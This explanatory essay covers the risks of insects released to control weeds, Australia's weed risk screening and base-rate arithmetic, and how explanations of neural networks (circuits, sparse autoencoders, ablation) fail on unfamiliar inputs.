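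Relatedness is a poorer guide to which plants an insect will attack when those plants belong to the same genus. *Phylogeny of Cirsium spp. in North America* reports no correlation between how closely thistles are related and which of them *Larinus planus* attacks. Wapshere's method can therefore identify thistles as the group to test, but finding that one native thistle is safe gives little evidence that another is.

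The usual next step is a no-choice test, which confines the insect with one plant species at a time, like the starvation tests of the prickly-pear programme. It shows which plants the insect can live on, which Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2014), in *Successes We May Not Have Had*, call the fundamental host range. The realised host range, the plants it uses in nature, is usually narrower, because a confined insect may accept plants that it would never choose. In South Africa, three leaf beetles being considered to control weedy nightshades bred on aubergine in the laboratory, although nobody had recorded them as pests of aubergine in their native range. Officials allowed their release. One is now abundant and damages its target heavily, and researchers know of a single attack on a private aubergine patch.

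In a choice test, researchers give the insect the weed and another plant together and compare how much it eats or how many eggs it lays on each. Because the weed is present, the test can greatly underestimate damage to the other plant where the weed is rare or absent, as it did for Platte thistle. Arnett and Louda therefore argue that no-choice tests are needed, even though they tend to exaggerate the damage.

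In open-field tests, researchers set out the test plants without cages in the insect's native region, where it is free to come and go. These tests come closest to showing natural behaviour, but the outcome still depends on the number of insects and the other plants nearby. Field results can also disagree with one another. In *Spillover of a biological control agent (Chrysolina quadrigemina) onto native St. Johnswort*, feeding trials and surveys of wild plants suggested that a beetle released against an introduced St John's wort might prefer a native one, while a planting experiment suggested the opposite. All three showed that the beetle readily eats the native plant.

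An insect's refusal of a plant in a no-choice test is good evidence that the plant is safe, but its acceptance is weak evidence of danger. A strong preference for another plant in a choice test is evidence of safety only where that other plant is present.

Even when an insect refuses a plant in a no-choice test, the result applies only to the insects and conditions tested. A moth that New Zealand released against gorse turned out to be a mixture of two populations with different host ranges, and testers had examined only one. In another case, a beetle fed on sunflowers because pollen from its target weed had landed on them.

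The second thistle weevil, *Larinus planus*, shows that adding native plants to the test list is not enough. It reached North America by accident, and Canadian researchers tested it on five native thistles before its deliberate release there in 1990. It preferred the target, Canada thistle (a European weed, despite its name), and grew better on it, so the researchers expected it to feed on the natives only occasionally. In Colorado in 2000, it destroyed more seed on a native thistle than on Canada thistle.

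### Critics, defenders and the rules

Francis Howarth, an entomologist in Hawaii, was the most persistent early critic of biocontrol and described its dangers to native species in papers published in 1983 and 1991. In a 1996 paper in *Ecology*, Daniel Simberloff and Peter Stiling argued that little harm from biocontrol had been documented partly because few people had looked for it. Simberloff also co-authored Louda's 1997 paper.

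Delfosse (2005), who was in charge of weed research at the US Department of Agriculture's research service, defended biocontrol practitioners in *Risk and ethics in biological control*. He objected that critics treated all kinds of agents as equally risky, ignored the benefits, and confused hazard (an agent's innate capacity to cause harm) with exposure (how much vulnerable species will encounter it). He accepted that some complaints about poor monitoring after releases were valid.

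His distinction fits the thistle weevil well. The weevil's hazard to native thistles was fairly clear in the 1960s, but the forecasters misjudged exposure.

Testing practice was already changing before the dispute. Until about 1960, researchers either ran no host-range tests or tested only crops. Over the next 30 years they tested more relatives of the weed, though mostly species from its native region. From about 1990 they increasingly included plants native to the country where they planned the release.

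The law changed over the same period. Australia passed a Biological Control Act in 1984. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty on plant pests, a standard for biocontrol agents called ISPM 3 was adopted in the mid-1990s and revised in 2005. Under ISPM 3, governments should have the risks analysed before a release, and monitoring afterwards is encouraged, but each country applies it through its own laws.

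New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act of 1996 is well regarded among practitioners. Officials weigh the benefits of a proposed agent against its adverse effects, and researchers may release insects only from the populations they tested. Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* reports follow-up surveys of 20 invertebrates and five fungi there, and judges that they support current testing practice. The surveys also found that the broom seed beetle attacked another plant, although researchers had predicted it would attack only its target.

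The United States has no dedicated biocontrol law. Anyone who wants to release an agent needs a permit from the Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS. An advisory group from several federal agencies reviews proposals for weed agents, including the list of test plants. APHIS then assesses the environmental effects and consults the wildlife agencies if the agent might affect an endangered species. *Successes We May Not Have Had* recommended that permits require monitoring of target and non-target species.

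APHIS can also withdraw permission, as it did with the tamarisk beetle. In 2000 it revoked all permits for shipping the thistle weevil between states, according to the Integrated Weed Control Project. By then the weevil had been breeding in the United States for 31 years. iBiocontrol's *musk thistle head weevil Rhinocyllus conicus* still lists it as approved in Canada but not in the United States, although the weevils can cross the border on their own.

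### How often agents harm other species

Two reviews have counted the attacks by weed agents worldwide.

| Measure | Suckling and Sforza | Hinz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents released | 512 | 457 |
| Attacked non-target plants in the field | 43 (8.4%) | 60 (13.1%) |
| Reduced a non-target plant's population, or could do so | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (0.4%), or 3 with the cactus moth |

Hinz and colleagues found more attacks partly because they also used theses, unpublished reports and personal communications. In both reviews, serious harm is rare, and the agents responsible are the cactus moth and thistle weevils, which attacked plants in the same genus as the target weed or a closely related genus.

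Most attacks were also limited in time or place. In 14% of the 132 cases, agents that had run out of their target weed briefly fed on unrelated plants. In another 44%, agents attacked relatives of the weed, but the attacks did not persist without the weed. In 33%, the attacks were sustained, meaning the agent could live on the other plant indefinitely. The remaining cases were unclear.

The share of agents recorded attacking non-target plants fell from 14.8% for releases up to 1960 to 5.3% for releases in 1991–2008. Better testing and stricter rules probably explain much of this decline, but there has also been less time to detect attacks by recent agents. The thistle weevil took about 20 years to appear on Platte thistle. With the same delay, an agent released in 2000 would have appeared on its new host in about 2020, after the review came out.

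Hinz and colleagues count 70 of the 132 cases, or 53%, as predicted or predictable. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant in question. In the remaining four, testers had examined the plant and wrongly judged it safe. Hinz and colleagues report these four as 0.3% of all releases, which understates the tests' error rate because most releases caused no attack that a test could have missed. If the 70 predictable cases are those in which the test data covered the plant, the tests missed four of 74 attacks, or about 5%, which is still a good result.

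Tests were worse at predicting how severe an attack would be. In 21 of the 70 predictable cases, the damage was greater than researchers had expected, and 19 of these involved thistle insects in North America. The predictable cases also include attacks that the data could have predicted but that decision-makers did not expect.

There is less evidence about agents released against insects. In 1997 Hawkins and Marino reported that 51 of 313 parasitoid species introduced to North America, about 16%, also attacked native insects. This is close to the share of weed agents that attack other plants, but researchers have rarely measured how these attacks affect native populations. A later review cited by Hinz and colleagues found that the parasitoids released between 1985 and 2015 had become more specialised.

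Some agents do no harm but also fail to control the weed. Suckling and Sforza cite estimates that 61% of weed agents establish themselves and 32% succeed in controlling the weed. A failed release still carries some risk and brings no benefit. The Chicago Botanic Garden review covered more than 425 papers, of which fewer than 3% were designed well enough to detect a decline in the weed and also showed that the insect had a measurable effect on it. Many programmes may have worked without anyone proving it, but the lack of proof makes their benefits harder to weigh against the harms.

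### Unmonitored effects and the cost of caution

Both reviews are mainly about direct attacks. Suckling and Sforza also looked for indirect effects and found four cases of moderate or greater harm, but they considered two of these hypothetical, including the rise in deer mice that fed on gall flies. They argue that indirect effects are unlikely to be large unless a keystone species is involved, and Fowler and Withers found none in New Zealand that arose from native enemies feeding on the agents. But few agents have been monitored as closely as Pearson and Callaway monitored the gall flies, so other indirect effects may have gone unnoticed.

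Suckling and Sforza also assume that someone would probably have noticed any large decline in a native plant. Platte thistle gives some reason to doubt this, because ecologists had already been studying its insects for 16 years when the weevil arrived. Without those records, the thinly scattered thistle might have declined for a long time before anyone linked the decline to an insect released in the 1960s.

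Rejecting more agents would also exclude some that control weeds. If regulators had known in advance which of the 512 agents would feed on other plants and had refused all 43, they would have prevented at most four cases of serious harm and lost 39 agents that did no lasting damage. In New Zealand about 24% of agents clearly reduced their target weed, and at that rate about nine of the 39 would have been successes. Real regulators would lose more, because they have to rely on laboratory tests that usually show a wider host range than the insect has in the field.

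Meanwhile the weeds keep spreading, and the alternatives to biocontrol, herbicides and digging, also damage native plants. Suckling and Sforza cite an estimate that the major American weed programmes of the twentieth century brought net benefits of more than $180 million a year, mostly from savings on herbicide. Such estimates leave out the value of native thistles and cacti, as did the decisions of 1957 and 1968.

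## Screening imported plants by their record of invasion elsewhere

Researchers can test a few candidate insects in quarantine, but gardeners and farmers ask to import far too many plants to study that way. Since 1997 Australian officials have screened new plants with a questionnaire, the Weed Risk Assessment, which gives most weight to whether a plant is already a weed somewhere else. That record has predicted invasions better than the plant's biological traits have. But most of the plants the system rejects would probably never have become weeds.

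### The questionnaire

People imported most of Australia's weeds on purpose, for gardens or farms (Weber, Panetta and colleagues 2009, *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*). By the late 1990s about 2,200 introduced plants were growing wild in the country. Half of them were on some list of weeds, and about 220 were legally declared noxious (Smith 1999, *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*). Controlling weeds was costing Australian agriculture more than A$3.3 billion a year.

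When someone applies to import a species, officials first check its identity and whether it is already established in Australia. Assessors then answer between 10 and 49 questions about its domestication, preferred climate, record in other countries, undesirable traits, reproduction and dispersal. Most answers add or subtract a point, but some count for more. A highly domesticated plant loses three points, an aquatic one gains five, and a plant that is a weed of farmland elsewhere can gain four. The assessors accept a plant that scores zero or less, reject one that scores seven or more, and set aside those in between for further evaluation.

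Suppose that a beekeeper applied to import spotted knapweed as a source of nectar. The assessors might answer as follows:

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does it suit Australia's climate, and how good are the climate data? | Left blank, which scores the maximum | 4 |
| Does it grow wild outside its native range? | Yes | 2 |
| Is it a weed of farmland elsewhere? | Yes | 4 |
| Is it a weed of natural areas elsewhere? | Yes | 4 |
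| Is a plant of the same genus a weed? | Yes, diffuse knapweed | 2 |
| Is it spiny? Is it parasitic? | No to both | 0 |
| Does it produce viable seed? | Yes | 1 |
| Does it spread from broken fragments? | No | −1 |
| Is its seed likely to contaminate farm produce? | Yes, alfalfa seed | 1 |
| Do people spread it on purpose? | Yes | 1 |
| Does it make more than 2,000 seeds per square metre? | Yes | 1 |
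| Does its seed persist in the soil? | Yes | 1 |
| **Total** | | **20** |

Of knapweed's 20 points, 12 come from its own record and that of its relatives. The other 8 would still be enough for rejection, but they reflect little that is specific to knapweed. Smith points out that most applications start with 5 points, because the plant suits some part of Australia and people intend to spread it. Viable seed adds a sixth. An applicant therefore has to show that the plant lacks weedy characteristics. This suits a country that would rather refuse a harmless plant than admit a weed.

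### How accurate the system is

Paul Pheloung tested the questionnaire on 370 species already growing in Australia. Up to 12 weed specialists rated each species, and their average ratings classed 286 as minor or serious weeds. Every serious weed scored at least 1, so the system would not have accepted any of them outright. Smith reanalysed the data and found that the system had rejected 70% of all the weeds and accepted 54% of the harmless plants.

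These figures depend on who decides what a weed is. Four of the five people who filled in the questionnaires had also helped to rate the species, so their opinions may have influenced both the answers and the ratings. When Smith used published lists of weeds instead, the system rejected 75% of the weeds but accepted only 40% of the harmless plants. The specialists considered half of the 134 species missing from those lists to be weeds.

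Accuracy also varied between plant families. Judged against the published lists, the system rejected 95% of the weeds in the daisy family and 70% of the weedy grasses, but it accepted none of the few harmless species tested from either family. Among the legumes it rejected only 40% of the weeds. Some crops scored much like weeds. Oats, for example, scored 1, the same as grader grass, a noxious weed of crops and pastures.

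Later tests elsewhere gave broadly similar results. *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared the system's performance in six regions. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reports that, on average across such tests, the system rejected 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of non-invaders. A second round of screening cut the share of undecided species from 27% to 10%. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system*, a report on a test in Florida, found that the tests differed in the proportion of weeds among the species tested and in how much evidence assessors needed before answering a question.

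Screening will probably work less well at the border than in tests, for two reasons. Lonsdale (2010) warns that researchers often build a screening system from one set of species and then evaluate it on samples of the same set, which usually contains too many extreme pests. Assessors may also use records that did not exist when the plants arrived. If a plant reached Australia in 1850 and became a weed in other countries only after 1900, assessors who score it today will count that record, which an official in 1850 could not have known.

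### Biological traits as predictors

In 1974 the botanist Herbert Baker published a list of characteristics of weeds, and ecologists have tried ever since to use such lists to predict which plants will become weeds. Smith describes a careful attempt in 1992 by Perrins and colleagues, who asked 65 scientists which annual plants were weeds and then tested 39 characteristics with five statistical methods. None of the methods gave conclusive results, and the characteristics that seemed to matter differed from one method to another.

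Some models did well on the species used to build them and worse on others. Rejmánek and Richardson developed a formula from 24 pine species, using seed weight, the age at which the trees first produce seeds, and the time between large seed crops. It classified those 24 very well, but among 34 other pines it correctly identified 14 of 20 invasive species and 8 of 14 non-invasive ones. Calling every species in one of the two main groups of pines invasive would have done at least as well.

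Reichard and Hamilton studied woody plants introduced to North America and held back a quarter of their data for testing. Their first model correctly identified 94% of the invasive species in that quarter but only 57% of the noninvasive species. They also used a classification tree, in which a computer finds the yes-or-no questions that best separate two groups. It identified 96% of the invasive species but only 45% of the noninvasive species.

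Traits may matter in particular settings. On five Mediterranean islands, Lloret et al. (2005) found that introduced plants were more abundant if they had large leaves, flowered for a long time, or relied on wind or vertebrates to disperse their seed. Fewer of these patterns appeared on individual islands, and the traits linked to abundance differed between farmland, disturbed ground and semi-natural vegetation. Lloret et al. found no well-defined set of traits that marks an invader. Moles and colleagues likewise noted a "conspicuous lack of success" in finding traits that consistently predict invasion, according to Journal of Ecology's *Editor's Choice* (2008).

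Smith tested the Australian questions while allowing for how closely the plants were related. If many weeds are daisies, anything that daisies share will look like a weed trait, whether or not it helps them to spread. Smith therefore compared weeds with their harmless relatives. A simple comparison had suggested that 18 questions separated weeds from other plants, but only two still did so in all three of the large plant groups tested, one about seeds that people spread by accident and one about seeds that float. What the assessors already knew about each plant in Australia may have influenced even their answers about accidental spread.

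Questions about a plant's history worked better than most. A record elsewhere as a weed of farmland distinguished weeds from harmless relatives in two of the three groups, and a record as a weed of gardens or disturbed ground did so in the third. Smith concluded that a plant's native distribution and its history of invasion elsewhere remain the best predictors.

### The number of individuals released

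In 2008 Hayes and Barry compared studies of many kinds of organism, building on a 2001 review by Kolar and Lodge. They found three variables associated with successful establishment across groups: a match of climate or habitat, success as an invader elsewhere, and the number of individuals that arrived or were released (Heger 2015). They found little support for them within any single group. Among plants, several reproductive traits were associated with invasion, mainly with how abundant a species became, but none of them predicted invasion in other groups.

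The number of plants released matters because small populations often die out by chance. If each plant had a 1% chance of founding a lasting population, independently of the others, a release of ten plants would succeed 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), 100 plants 63%, and 500 plants 99%. An Allee effect would make the difference larger.

Differences in how many individuals people release can mislead researchers who are looking for other causes of invasion. In 1996 Case found that introduced birds established themselves most often on islands where many native birds had gone extinct, but had no data on how many birds people had released. If people released more birds on the islands they had altered most, the number released might explain part of the pattern. A plant's record has the same problem. A rarely grown plant may look safe only because few people have planted it, giving it fewer chances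 to escape than a popular garden plant.

The Australian questionnaire partly allows for this, since the score for whether a plant grows wild abroad also depends on whether people have introduced it repeatedly. It has no question about how many plants the applicant intends to import or where they will go, so a species first imported as a botanical curiosity could pass and later sell in the millions.

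### Why a record elsewhere helps, and when it fails

A plant may become a weed because it left its natural enemies behind, because the local soil organisms suit it, because farmers cleared its competitors, or because people planted a lot of it. A list of traits can include only the causes that somebody has thought of and measured, and each must be weighted correctly. The plant's record in another country reflects the combined effect of all the causes, including any that nobody has identified. Ecologists still disagree about why spotted knapweed spread across Montana, but an official in another country with a similar climate could refuse to import it because of that spread, without knowing the cause.

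A plant's record of invasion elsewhere is a good guide only if the causes are much the same in the new place. Climate is the easiest to check, and Australia's screening questionnaire gives a weed's record less weight when good data show that the country's climate does not suit the plant. Other differences are harder to see. The cane toad's success in other tropical countries correctly suggested that it would thrive in Queensland. But neither Puerto Rico nor Hawaii had monitor lizards or quolls, so the toad's history there could not have revealed its worst effect in Australia, the poisoning of these predators.

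A species that nobody has moved before has no record of invasion elsewhere. This gap may matter more in future, because many of the plants introduced to Australia recently may have spent less time in other countries. Australia's older weeds came mostly from Europe and the Mediterranean, while most recent introductions are ornamental plants, and most come from Africa and the Americas.

A record can also be too short to show harm, since many invaders go through a lag phase before they spread. In 1993 Scott and Panetta tried to predict which South African plants had become weeds in Australia from their taxonomy, their distribution and whether they were weeds in other countries. Their model explained 40% of the variation among plants that had been in Australia for more than 140 years, but only about 9% among more recent arrivals. Some of the recent arrivals may not yet have had time to become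 weeds. The model worked only for agricultural weeds, and no combination of variables predicted weeds of natural areas.

### Why most rejected plants would have been harmless

Even an accurate test gives many false alarms when the condition it tests for is rare. The share of imported plants that become weeds, known as the base rate, is small. Under Williamson's tens rule, a common estimate, about 10% of imported species escape into the wild, 10% of those establish themselves, and 10% of the established species become pests, so one in 1,000 imported species would become a pest.

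Williamson gave a range of 5–20% for each step, which gives an overall range of 0.01% to 0.8%. An estimate for Australia, 0.23%, falls within it. Some groups of plants exceed it. Researchers introduced 463 grasses and legumes to northern Australia as pasture plants, and 13% became weeds. Unlike accidental arrivals, these plants had been chosen for the climate and helped to establish. The rate for the last step also depends on what counts as a pest. Of Australia's 2,200 established species, 10% are noxious, in line with the rule, but 50% appear on at least one list of weeds.

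For plants that people import on purpose, Smith considered a base rate of 2% to 5.6% most likely. At 2%, a test that is 85% accurate for both weeds and harmless plants would sort 1,000 species like this:

| | Would become weeds | Would be harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 17 | 147 | 164 |
| Accepted | 3 | 833 | 836 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 17 of the 164 rejected plants, or about 10%, would have become weeds. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune (1999), in *When to ignore advice*, applied decision theory to this problem. If b is the base rate and a is the accuracy, the share of rejected plants that would have become weeds is:

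ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

At a base rate of 5.6%, the share of rejected plants that are real weeds rises to 25%. For that share to reach half, the accuracy would have to equal one minus the base rate, which is 98% at the lower base rate and about 94% at the higher one.

The 85% is too generous. It counts sending a weed for further evaluation as a correct result, and 77% of Pheloung's 370 species were weeds. Since the system accepted only 54% of the harmless plants, it must have held back about 94% of the weeds to reach 85% overall. Among 1,000 imports, it would hold back 19 of the 20 weeds along with 451 harmless plants, so only 4% of the plants held back would be weeds. Further evaluation would then clear some of the 451. *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness, with emphasis on weed risk assessment* (Lonsdale, Pheloung and Caley, 2007) corrects for the excess of weeds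 in the test set when calculating the probability that a plant with a given score is a weed.

### Whether rejection still pays

A forecast that a plant will become a weed can be worth following even if it is usually wrong, provided that admitting a weed does much more harm than rejecting a harmless plant. In the table, rejecting 164 plants keeps out 17 weeds and 147 harmless plants. This is worthwhile if one weed does more than 147/17, or about 8.6, times as much harm as a harmless plant does good.

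Australian figures suggest that keeping out the weeds is often worth the loss of the harmless plants rejected with them. Weeds cost the country A$3.3 billion a year, or about A$3 million for each of the roughly 1,100 species on weed lists. At that rate, 17 weeds would cost A$51 million a year, so the 147 harmless plants would each have to be worth about A$350,000 a year to make up for it. Few would be. Of the 463 pasture plants, 96% had no use, and under 1% were useful without also causing weed problems.

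This estimate is rough. A few species probably cause most of the cost, and a new weed may take decades to become expensive, while a nursery loses its sales at once. The average also obscures the occasional valuable crop among the rejected plants. But the margin is wide enough to allow for considerable error. Screening should pay off even more for animals, which tend to become invasive more often than plants. If a quarter of imported animal species became harmful, the same 85% accuracy would make 65% of the rejections correct.

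Researchers have done little systematic comparison of screening methods. *Weed risk assessment* (2012) distinguishes statistical models, scoring systems such as Australia's, and expert judgement, and notes that researchers rarely evaluate how well each works.

Lonsdale had suggested in 1994 that officials instead admit only the species likely to be useful, since almost any plant might become a weed in the right circumstances and usefulness might be easier to predict. Smith thought this too radical for governments to accept. It also has its own base-rate problem. If 4% of 1,000 plants are useful, as in the pasture trials, a test with 85% accuracy would admit 34 useful plants and 144 useless ones. But that is only 178 plants in all, compared with 836 in the table, which would give far fewer weeds the chance to establish themselves.

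## Simplified explanations of neural networks under new inputs and fine-tuning

An explanation of a neural network, like a plant's record of invasion elsewhere, may not hold under new conditions. Researchers derive it from one set of inputs and one set of trained weights, and either can change afterwards. Explanations that match a network almost perfectly on familiar inputs often fail on unfamiliar ones. Experiments that remove a component can understate its importance, because other components compensate. After further training, many of a network's internal features remain recognisable, but an earlier explanation may not show which components will matter.

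### How researchers explain a network

A neural network is a computer program made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Most of the networks discussed here are language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

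Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. A component can be any of these parts, from a single neuron to a whole layer. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The network turns the final total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A component's activations are the numbers it produces for a particular text.

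To find out what a component does, researchers often switch it off and see what changes, which is called ablation, much as Paine did by removing starfish. They can replace the component's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text.

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers identify as producing one behaviour, such as completing a sum. They test it by ablating everything else and checking that the behaviour remains. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express the original network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, ideally corresponds to one idea, and researchers label it by looking at texts that activate it.

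A circuit or a list of features is a coarse model of a neural network. It can fail under distribution shift, when the inputs differ from those researchers used to train or explain the network, or after fine-tuning, when a developer trains the network further, usually on a narrow set of examples.

### A simplification that matched only familiar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplified versions of small transformers on inputs unlike the training data. They trained the networks to predict closing brackets in 200,000 sequences, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The networks had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this to find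 the bracket that needed closing.

An attention head finds a token by matching lists of numbers. Each position has a query, which represents the information to look for, and a key, which represents the information the position contains. The head multiplies the query by each key, number by number, adds up the products to get a score, and attends most to the position with the highest score.

To simplify the second layer's attention head, Friedman and colleagues ran 1,000 training sequences through the network and collected the head's keys and queries. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these varied most, and kept only the top few. Then they put the reduced keys and queries back into the network and compared its predictions with the original's.

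Reduced to four directions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on new sequences whose structure had appeared in training. On sequences with unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. On sequences nested more than ten deep, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight directions failed on sequences at depths of 11 and 12 that the original got right. Someone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated what the original network could do.

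To see how this can happen, suppose keys and queries have two numbers each, the first number varies much more than the second, and the query is (5, 1). The simplified network keeps only the first number of each.

| Sequence | Candidate bracket | Key | Full score | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Correct | (2, 0.5) | 10.5 | 10 |
| Familiar | Wrong | (−2, 0.5) | −9.5 | −10 |
| Unfamiliar | Correct | (2, 0.5) | 10.5 | 10 |
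| Unfamiliar | Wrong | (2.1, −0.5) | 10 | 10.5 |

The second number doesn't affect the choice in the familiar sequence, so dropping it seems harmless. But in the unfamiliar sequence, the two candidates are nearly equal on the first number, and only the second separates them. Friedman and colleagues found something similar in the real networks. The directions they kept captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but missed finer distinctions that the network needed for unfamiliar sequences.

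Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The researchers forced the head to attend only to its highest-scoring position, a change that did not depend on any sample of data. This version matched the original on every test except deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so it would have led someone to overestimate the network's accuracy there.

The researchers then trained larger networks to predict the next character of Java programs and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified heads agreed with the originals less often on these languages than on Java. The gap was largest for tasks that need precise matching, such as copying a name used earlier in the program. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no noticeable gap, perhaps because other cues in human-written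 code help the model predict the right bracket.

Collecting keys and queries from more varied inputs might reduce these gaps, just as more varied climate records would improve a species range model. Friedman and colleagues doubt that this would always work, because a direction that accounts for little of the variation can still be essential in rare cases. They compare their result to research on the retina, where experiments with simple bars and grids could not have revealed neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

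Their networks were small, and they simplified one attention head at a time. They also tested only one way of explaining a network, so the result did not establish that circuits or sparse autoencoders would fail in the same way. Researchers have since tested both.

### Circuits on variants of the same task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also explains how a network handles other versions. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and two newer models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They measured how well a circuit reproduces the full network with a faithfulness score:

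faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. The score compares m for the circuit alone (C), the full network (G), and the network with everything ablated (∅). If m is 10 for the full network and 0 for the ablated one, a circuit with an m of 9 scores 0.9.

In the entity-binding task, the network is given a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output the contents of one box. Rai and colleagues made versions of each task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. For every pair of related versions, they found a circuit on each and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored worse than the one found on that version by more than measurement noise.

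| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction only | In neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying who receives an object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Each pair allows two transfers, so 172 of 272 (63%) succeeded. Some failures were large. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, so an explanation can hold over some changes in the input, but the results do not show how to predict which ones.

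A circuit with high faithfulness can also combine more than one mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with entity-binding questions, the usual method returned one circuit, which had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding. About 98% of the mixed circuit's connections had appeared in at least one of the circuits found for each task alone, which suggests that it combined two mechanisms. They propose grouping examples by the components that contribute most to each one, and then finding a circuit for each group.

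*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a circuit with good average faithfulness may fail on individual inputs, and cites earlier work in which circuits generalised poorly to examples chosen to break them. Comparing several candidate circuits does not fully solve the problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the more faithful of two circuits sometimes behaved worse on held-out data. Among the misranked pairs in one of its tests, the more faithful circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse.

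### Probes and sparse autoencoders on new inputs

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, for example to detect whether a text is about a politician. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that probes built from sparse autoencoder features often generalised worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. The paper compared them on eight tasks with altered inputs, such as text translated into another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate activations into meaningful concepts, so probes built from their features might be expected to cope better with unfamiliar inputs.

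A feature's label can be accurate for English text without indicating that the feature works less well in other languages. One feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was 0.64 on French translations. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded more weakly in all of them, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

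Kantamneni and colleagues also considered whether the probes had relied on irrelevant features that happened to match the training data. Removing these features improved the AUC by only 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the probes had lost on the new inputs. The main problem seems to be the features themselves. Logistic regression did better with the same activations, so the network contained at least some of the information the features missed.

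Linear probes on raw activations can also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data paired concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. Both linear probes and sparse autoencoders failed on the new pair. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of dictionary entries separately for each input, recovered the concepts. The toy example does not show that sparse coding would work in a large language model.

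In image recognition, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did better on unfamiliar kinds of image than classifiers built on the network's original outputs. Its authors speculate that the classifiers were easier to fit because the autoencoders had already been trained on a large image collection. Whether autoencoder features generalise may therefore depend on the network, the task and the autoencoder's training data.

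### When other components compensate for an ablated one

Ablation has a different weakness, which appears even when the inputs stay the same. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-weight language model in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the predicted token. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. In the seal example, the direct effect corresponds to the hake that seals no longer eat, and the total effect to the change in hake after the predatory fish respond.

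The researchers expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the leading token, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers called the attention layers' response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

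When a network compensates for an ablated component, ablation can reverse the ranking of components by importance. Suppose component A has a direct effect of 1.0 and the network restores 70% of it after ablation, while component B has a direct effect of 0.4 and the network restores none. Ablation gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.4, although A contributes more in the intact network. McGrath and colleagues warn that the most important components may be the ones whose removal has the least visible effect.

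Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured this self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. They found self-repair in models of many sizes, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the network did better without the head.

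Part of it comes from arithmetic and not from any component taking over. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by less, and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the change in the logit from this source alone is:

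Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

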